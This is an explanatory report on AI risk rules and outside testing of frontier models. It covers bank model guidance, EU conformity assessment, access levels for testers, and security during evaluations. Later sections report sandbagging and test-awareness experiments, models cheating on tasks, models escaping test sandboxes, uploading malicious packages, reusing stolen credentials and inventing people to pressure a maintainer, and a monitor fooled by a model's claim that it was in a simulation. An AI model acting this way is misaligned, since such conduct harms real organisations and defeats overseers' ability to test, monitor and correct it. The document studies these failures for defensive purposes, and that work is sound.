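US bank supervisors have had guidance on testing statistical models since 2011. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its outputs with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 4% did, the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. The bank keeps monitoring the model for as long as it is in use, because customers and markets change. When a business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely.

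The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The agencies call this "effective challenge". The reviewers can be the bank's own employees, who are less independent than outside testers. But employees can see the bank's data and keep reviewing a model for years, which few outside testers can do. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

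A footnote in this guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk policies. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that estimates credit risk but not a language model that summarises loan applications. It is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

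One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that banks can easily compare a predicted probability of default with the outcome, but no later event shows whether a summary was good. A bank could still have staff check a sample of summaries against the original files and count the omissions that would have changed a lending decision. The exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on some of their most capable models. In April, the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI "in the near future", according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

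The EU treats AI that judges the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection.

### Infrastructure

NIST is preparing a guide for organisations that run critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined the plan in April. The plan covers ordinary computing and the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. The guide will describe risk management practices for operators to consider in sectors such as energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It is part of a voluntary framework, so a power company would not have to follow it unless another rule made it binding.

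The EU's high-risk category includes AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified that a safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for efficiency or convenience don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

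A system that closes a gas valve when the pressure gets too high is clearly a safety component. A system that forecasts electricity demand to save money probably isn't, but a bad enough forecast might contribute to a blackout. The company that sells the forecasting system makes the initial judgement about whether it is a safety component.

### The EU's conformity assessment, step by step

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July amendments moved the start date for listed uses, such as credit scoring and infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and device law applies in the meantime. The European Union said the main reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

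Once the rules apply, a provider will have to go through these steps:

1. **Classify the system.** The provider states the system's purpose and checks whether it is high-risk. If the system belongs to a listed field but the provider thinks it poses no significant risk, the provider must document its reasons and register the system.
2. **Build and test it.** The provider manages risks, checks the quality of its data, makes human oversight possible and tests accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It records this work in technical documentation and runs a quality management system.
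3. **Assess conformity.** The provider or a notified body checks the system against the Act's requirements.
4. **Declare and mark it.** The provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It also registers systems for listed uses.
5. **Keep watching.** The provider monitors the system, reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment after any substantial modification.

The type of system determines who carries out the third step.

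| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device in class IIa or above | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in water or electricity supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification | Notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |

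Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has recognised as a way of meeting the law. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, allow manufacturers that follow these standards to assess their own products. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also followed standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

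A notified body can ask the provider for further tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. By contrast, a provider that assesses itself faces no outside check unless an authority investigates. An app that helps doctors assess moles needs outside approval, while a system that prevents a water company from overdosing chlorine does not, although its failure could hurt far more people. The difference comes more from existing product law than from the size of the risk.

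Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make a system safer.

### A triage assistant built on someone else's model

Suppose a hospital builds an emergency department assistant on a general-purpose model that the model's developer updates every month. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The hospital also supplies the assistant to two neighbouring hospitals, so it can't rely on the special rules for tools that a hospital makes only for itself.

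In the United States, the assistant would probably count as a medical device because nurses would use it for time-critical decisions. In the EU, it would be a medical device, and the AI Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. When a system falls under both sets of rules, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the device procedure, so a notified body would assess the assistant. The amendments set no special date for such systems, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier of the two possible dates, December 2027.

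| Party | What it has to test or check |
|---|---|
| Model maker | Severe risks from the model itself, such as help with weapons, if it is covered by the rules for frontier developers |
| First hospital, as provider | Whether the assistant is safe and accurate for triage, including after updates |
| FDA or notified body | Whether the first hospital's evidence is good enough |
| Neighbouring hospitals, as deployers | Whether staff follow the instructions and the assistant works properly for their own patients |

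The first hospital could begin by running recorded cases through the assistant and counting how often the assistant underrated an emergency, both overall and for groups such as children and people who speak little English. The hospital should then test nurses with and without the assistant, since the trials by Bean and Goh show that the model's own score may not predict the nurses' scores.

Monthly updates make this much harder. Suppose the assistant underrates 2% of emergencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, the hospital would need about 1,140 recorded emergencies for each version, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same cases. It could run those cases by computer every month, but it couldn't repeat the trial with nurses so often. It would do better to stay on one version for perhaps six months and test a replacement before switching.

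A change control plan could set the tests that every new version must pass and require a new trial whenever the advice changes in more than a few cases. It is unclear whether FDA would accept such a plan when another company decides what to change. The AI Act also exempts some planned changes from reassessment, but that exemption is for systems that continue to learn after release, and replacing the underlying model may not qualify.

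To do any of this, the hospital needs several things from the maker:

- a fixed identifier for each version, and notice before it changes or disappears;
- the model's known limitations and the ways in which it tends to fail;
- any changes to refusals, content policies or output format;
- access to each new version for testing before patients depend on it.

If an update made the model refuse to discuss overdoses, a nurse with a poisoned patient would get no rating, even though the change may have looked minor to the model's maker. Hall Render lists refusals and version control among the safety-critical features that a third-party model may influence, and notes that device companies may have little access to information about these features.

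American device law gives the hospital no clear right to this information. FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model makers would confidentially describe their models to the agency. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file would help FDA's reviewers more than the hospital, which might never see its contents.

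The EU goes further and already requires makers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on them. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker and the hospital will have to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the hospital needs to comply. This duty covers even open-source general-purpose models, and the July amendments added fines for breaching it.

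A separate rule covers someone who turns a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as many providers may prefer to do. The rule for models built into other systems has no such exception, but a model's provider could still refuse to supply hospitals.

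The agreement should also guarantee that each version stays available for a minimum period. Otherwise the maker might retire the old version before the hospital has finished testing the new one, and the hospital would have to switch off the assistant or use a version it hasn't tested.

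## How much access outside testers get, and what each level reveals

An outside tester of a frontier model can examine only what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Even in a month, a team with only the public chatbot would learn little about what the model can do without its safeguards, and a team given the model's complete internals for two days might not finish setting up its software.

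### Access to the model

Testers without pre-release access have to use the same product as everyone else, with its filters and request limits. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, because it refused some of their prompts and a weaker model answered others. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

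Black-box access before release lets testers send prompts and read outputs. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, it can also include the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from a decision not to help. Testers may also get the helpful-only model, permission to switch off the filters, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If an early checkpoint could answer a set of questions and the final model can't, training may have hidden the ability without removing it.

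Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal signals, such as token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives the first token of a dangerous answer a probability of 0.1%. Testers who see only outputs have a 37% chance of missing that answer in 1,000 attempts, while testers who see the probabilities can read that 0.1% after one request. The advantage is smaller for models that reason at length, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it.

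Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the testers' own data as grey-box access. Safety training can teach a model to refuse without erasing what it knows, and a little further training may make that knowledge accessible again. Fine-tuning access matters most if customers can fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same. Testers may also see the filters' output for each prompt, so they can tell whether a filter or the model stopped a request.

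White-box access also lets testers view and change activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. They can train a probe, a small classifier for detecting a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany lying. They can then strengthen or suppress that pattern, a technique called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Gradients measure how small changes to an input or to the model would affect the output, so testers can calculate a promising attack instead of guessing. Finally, testers can choose the loss function, the formula that defines an error during training, to train the model towards the exact behaviour that worries them.

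### Information and time

Facts about a model can change what a score means. A low score on a virology test is plausible if the developer removed virology papers from the training data, but looks suspicious if it left them in. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, may explain a refusal that would otherwise look like ignorance. Red-teamers can use details of the safeguards, such as each filter's error rate, to decide where to attack first.

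The company's own test results are probably the most useful information outside testers can get. At the lowest level of access, the company only confirms that its results don't conflict with the testers' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. This takes little effort, but the testers can't check the company's claim. At the highest level, the testers get full reports and transcripts, which can expose flaws like the one in OpenAI's protein test.

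Time limits how much of this access testers can use. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat failed runs. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A longer period costs more, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version different from the one tested.

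More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Token probabilities, for example, save testers time by giving steadier results from fewer samples. But extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. Even complete documentation may not help black-box testers find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

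Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, raw reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only version, control over filters | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter verdicts | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, the filters themselves |
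| Information | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, filter design and performance, brief statements about internal tests | Tool and model settings, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
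| Standard in the EU Code, as the authors read it | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the Code, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They matched their levels to three standards that the Code mentions. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply.

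The first level is also less clear than it looks in the table. Charnock and colleagues say its testers have too little time to repeat or redesign their tests, yet give them the same 20-day minimum as testers at the second level.

### Does this model hide a dangerous capability?

Suppose a new model scores 20% on a virology test where its predecessor scored 50%. The new model may know less virology, its safety training may make it refuse or give vague answers, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can).

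At Access Level 1, the testers run the helpful-only version with the filters off. If the score jumps to 50%, refusals caused the earlier low score. If it rises only to 22%, the testers read the model's reasoning. If the model wrote that a high score might delay its release, they have found sandbagging. If the reasoning looks honest, they can report that they found no sign of a hidden ability, but they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming without revealing it in its reasoning.

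At Access Level 2, testers fine-tune the model on 200 correctly answered questions and test it on different ones. If the score rises to 48%, the model probably already had the knowledge, because 200 examples are unlikely to teach that much virology. Testers can check this by giving the same training to an older model known to be weak in biology. If the new model's score stays low, the model may lack the knowledge, or the training may have been too brief to bring it out.

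At Access Level 3, the testers can look for signs of concealment directly. They might train a probe on examples where they told the model to fail on purpose, then apply it to the virology answers. They could also suppress the activations associated with being tested and rerun the questions. In the company's transcripts, they might find that an earlier checkpoint scored 50%. Clean results on all these checks would still leave some doubt, because a probe trained on a model that was told to fail might not detect one that fails on purpose without being told to.

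Fine-tuning, at the second level, probably helps testers most in learning what a model can do. The third level is more useful for finding out why the model behaved as it did.

### What testers have had in practice

Most published testing times are shorter than 20 business days. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these figures and a newer one from Anthropic. Apollo Research, one of the testers, specialises in detecting deception by AI models.

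| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
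| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

METR came closest to the Code's figure. Its access to a first version of GPT-5 began 20 business days before the release, though its evaluation took only three weeks. Charnock and colleagues give the time for Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one place and one week in another. UK AISI's access began seven days before the launch.

Companies often don't publish how long testers had, so the table may not be typical. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared companies' practices, based largely on their survey answers. The longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. Two months later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no company seemed to have given outsiders more than 20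 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, but the company didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't easily check its answer.

A short testing period can mean that a model is released without an outside tester's verdict. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

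Access has also been shallow. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the deepest access that OpenAI or xAI reported was a helpful-only or base model without filters. Google switched off the filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not report providing a helpful-only version. All of this falls within the first level. There have been some exceptions, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes details of how their filters worked and how the filters scored particular prompts. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside testers who had tried full white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release.

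Companies have recently begun to share more information with outside testers. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and reports of incidents inside the company. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) when it left out the affected attempts. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

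METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had ten days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a small number of its own tests, but it based its conclusions mainly on the material from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks.

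Relying mostly on tests the developer ran is a sensible way to use two weeks, and 212 scores are far more than METR could have produced itself. But it makes the outside assessment less independent. It would help if METR could choose a few of the benchmarks at random and rerun them.

Outside testers don't examine every new model. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 but did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI and Apollo both tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI found that Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task even when the limits were explicit, including by carrying out simulated attacks on the software supply chain in a minority of cases.

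### Does deeper access find more?

Research on open models, whose weights anyone can download, suggests that deeper access reveals more. Charnock and colleagues cite two main works. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that black-box methods were unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. In 2025, Che and colleagues found that red-teaming with access to a model's internal state gave more robust results than prompting alone. Attacks on a model's internals can also reveal dangerous capabilities that prompting misses.

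This is good evidence that white-box methods can find more, but it doesn't show how much more they would find in a closed frontier model within two weeks. The case also comes from a fairly small group of researchers, and Casper is one of Charnock's co-authors.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Testers who see only outputs and reasoning will miss this unless the model writes it down.

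In an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI, the o3 model's belief that it was being tested made it look safer than it was. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic found signs of such awareness in its activations 6.5% of the time. Using another method, which translates activations into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing about being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

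These results are persuasive evidence of the limits of visible reasoning, but weaker support for giving outsiders full white-box access. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is more than normal black-box access but much less than access to activations. Anthropic's own staff did the work on Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show what outsiders would have achieved. Methods that read activations can also make mistakes, for example by responding to text that only resembles a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would also benefit professionally from the access it recommends.

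Still, recent models have strengthened Apollo's case. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may just mention them less. Testers can't tell which is true from its reasoning alone, but they might be able to from its activations. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, and says this shows the importance of developing auditing methods that look beyond a model's reasoning.

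Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to at least activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. Charnock and colleagues put activations in their third level of access and the other three in their second. This difference could matter in Europe, where Apollo wants official guidelines to define "state of the art" access. The Code already lists activations and gradients as examples of adequate access. Apollo cites that passage as applying to in-house evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute's summary applies it to outside ones as well.

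### Theft, staff time and delay

Developers worry most that deeper access will enable theft. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers. A skilled tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights, from activations and gradients. Testers who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

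The risk of misuse doesn't increase in the same way with deeper access. The first level already includes a helpful-only model, which a malicious tester could use to plan a cyberattack. A company that provides this model therefore accepts a serious risk even if it never gives testers access to activations.

Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably handle these risks. Testers could use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises. They consider the second level clearly feasible today, but acknowledge that some of the technology for the third is still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix of the risks of different types of access.

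They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak because companies have volunteered for a week or two of mostly black-box testing, which is little evidence that they would gain from a month of white-box testing.

Staff time may be harder to find than technical solutions. Somebody has to build the interface, answer the testers' questions and supervise their work, probably while the company is preparing a release. A standard procedure and a single contact person would reduce this burden but not remove it.

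Four weeks of testing is also a long time for companies that release a new frontier model every few months. The delay could be shorter, because outsiders can work while the company runs its own tests. Companies can also separate outside assessment from releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of confidential information. METR assessed all four companies over the same month, whether or not they were about to release anything. This approach can't replace a check on a particular model before release, but it covers models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

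The Frontier Model Forum wants access to depend on the purpose of the assessment. It thinks outside assessment adds most when a model is near or above a danger threshold, or when the developer is using a new kind of safeguard. For a model far below the thresholds, outsiders may only need to check some of the developer's own work. The Forum says that testers should always get "only the minimum information necessary", and that companies should protect their training data and weights.

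This would save money and expert time, and it works well when the developer's tests are reliable. But the hypothetical model that scored 20% in virology might be hiding its ability. If so, it would appear far below the threshold, and the Forum's approach would give outsiders the least access when they needed the most. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring deeper access when a score is surprisingly low for a model's general ability, or when the model shows signs of recognising tests.

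Apollo proposes a rule of parity instead. If a company's own evaluators used a particular kind of access, outside testers should get something equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, a developer that suppressed a model's awareness of testing in its own experiments would have to let outsiders do the same. The rule would adapt as methods improve, and companies would find it hard to call a method useless after relying on it themselves. But it would give a company a reason to do less white-box testing, since it wouldn't have to share kinds of access it hadn't used internally. To prevent that, a law could combine parity with a fixed minimum level of access, such as raw reasoning, a helpful-only version of the model and fine-tuning.

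## Security rules, contracts and legal protection for outside testers

Criminals and rival companies would like the access that a developer gives outside testers, such as a helpful-only model, raw reasoning and fine-tuning. Someone could steal the model's weights through a tester's account. Notes on the filters could leak and show attackers which ones are weakest. A dishonest tester could use an unfiltered model to plan a real attack. A model could also reach systems outside the test and damage them, which happened several times in 2026.

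A model leak is hard to undo. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could copy it.

### RUSI's threat list and matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of outside testing. Their report for RUSI drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The risks are:

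- model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how a company built its model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor;
- safety bypass, or getting around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, such as the theft of a tester's password;
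- access persistence, when an account still works after the test is over.

They add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the others.

The report's Access–Risk Matrix pairs these risks with eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to reaching the computers that run the model. It rates most combinations low, medium or high. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. The rating doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Sending prompts, for example, is rated high for safety bypass, although every customer can do it. A high rating is therefore a reason to add protections, but not necessarily to refuse access.

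Suppose a biosecurity group asks to fine-tune an unreleased model on 200 virology questions to see whether its usual answers understate its knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning is in the matrix's row for changing a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. The company could lower the risk by training a private copy on the group's questions itself, on its own servers, and letting the group send prompts to that copy.

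| Risk | Matrix rating | With a private copy on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Lower, because the weights never leave |
| Capability reconstruction | Not rated | Little change |
| Model manipulation | High | Much lower, because customers never use the copy |
| Safety bypass | High | Still high, because a little training can weaken refusals |
| Weaponisation | High | Still high, because a tester or thief could misuse the copy |
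| Accidental exposure | Medium | The group's records of dangerous answers could leak |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A stolen login would open the weakened copy |
| Access persistence | High | Low if the company deletes the copy on a fixed date |

The ratings in the second column come from the matrix, and the third column applies the matrix to this case. The company could reasonably approve the request if it also vetted the testers, gave them hardware security keys and limited the number of prompts. The matrix works well as a checklist here, but its ratings depend heavily on how the company provides access.

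The matrix has one serious gap because Hurel and colleagues concentrated on human attackers and human mistakes, and mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model. Its row for tools and network access has no rating for weaponisation. Within three months of the report's publication in May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all disclosed that models with network access had acted against real organisations.

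### What each protection costs

Several protections are ordinary computer security, while others are specific to AI models.

| Protection | Main cost | Does it work at frontier scale today? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting testers and their employers | Delay, and the exclusion of some capable people | Yes |
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Testers can't follow an unexpected lead without asking | Yes |
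| Time-limited accounts | Late retests need new approval | Yes |
| Logging every session | The company can see the testers' questions | Yes |
| On-site reading rooms | Travel, slow work and limited software | Yes, for small teams |
| Controlled interfaces (the weights stay on the company's servers) | Engineering time, and only the experiments that the interface allows | Yes for prompts and fine-tuning; only partly for activations and gradients |
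| Secure enclaves | Complex setup and some loss of speed | Partly |
| Encrypted computation | An enormous loss of speed | No |

Vetting is probably the most important protection against a dishonest tester, because no technical measure can stop an authorised person from remembering a dangerous answer. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff and assessing the testing organisation's own security before granting access. Small groups may struggle to pass such an assessment. A developer that does its own vetting could reject its critics, so it would be better for an independent body to vet each tester once on behalf of all developers.

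Logging helps a company notice a stolen account or an attempt to copy the model. But if the company reads the testers' questions, it could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the test useless. Security staff should be able to see the logs without passing them to the people who train models.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted outside the chip and shields it from the machine's other software. It can prevent the tester from copying the model's weights and the company from reading the tester's questions. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software is running, which helps testers confirm that they have the right model. AI chips with this feature are available, but a frontier model runs on many chips, and researchers keep finding ways to attack the hardware. No developer seems to have published a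 full outside evaluation of a frontier model done this way.

Encrypted computation would go further, because the computer would work on the data without decrypting it. For large models, it can easily be thousands of times slower. A test that now takes a day would take almost three years if it ran a thousand times slower.

For most tests, a developer can therefore rely on a controlled interface, vetted staff and accounts that expire. It can reserve the reading room for the few documents or model versions that would do the most harm if they leaked.

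### Tests that reached real systems

These protections mostly guard the model against people. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

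All four exercises came from the same outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

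In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It changed its mind after further experiments, in which it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet.

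UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

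In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a technical report examined why this happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

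In these cases, the testers had told the models to hack something and had turned off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But testers need those conditions to measure dangerous capabilities, so they can't avoid the problem by keeping the safeguards on.

### Isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification

The first rule is to keep test environments off the internet unless the testers can justify a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The environment may connect only to the model, and the testers must verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, they should have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision. The earlier failure began with a misunderstanding,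 so a named person on each side should also sign off the configuration.

An isolated model may look less capable than it is because it can't download tools. Testers can reduce this problem by putting the usual tools inside the environment. If a test needs the internet, they could allow only a short list of sites. UK AISI has tightened its controls on internet access since its incident (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and open access is no longer its standard practice (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Testers should also separate the runs from one another. In the UK test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

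Testers should also check that the task has a permitted solution. In some of the UK runs, the model inferred from a faulty prompt that there was none. Anthropic now wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "There is no internet access" may be false. Clear limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, though Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

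Monitoring has to happen during the test. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed its fourth incident, which dated from January. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. UK AISI detected its incident sooner because its general security system flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, but by then the model had been acting for up to three days.

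A monitor should watch the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

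When a model goes outside its limits, the monitor should block the action and end the run without waiting for a person. Someone on duty should have the authority to stop all related tests. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. The Australian guidance also recommends that testers rehearse an emergency shutdown and use short-lived credentials they can quickly revoke.

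The people affected need to know quickly, because they may not have noticed the intrusion. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of that week had detected the intrusion. Stolen credentials can do more damage over a weekend, so a limit of 24 hours would be reasonable. The tester should tell the developer at the same time, and both should publish an account once the affected systems are safe. Anthropic and UK AISI each published one within about a week.

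Improving security also took time away from testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. During that pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Testers who prepare security measures in advance are less likely to have to stop when testing is most needed.

### What the contract should settle

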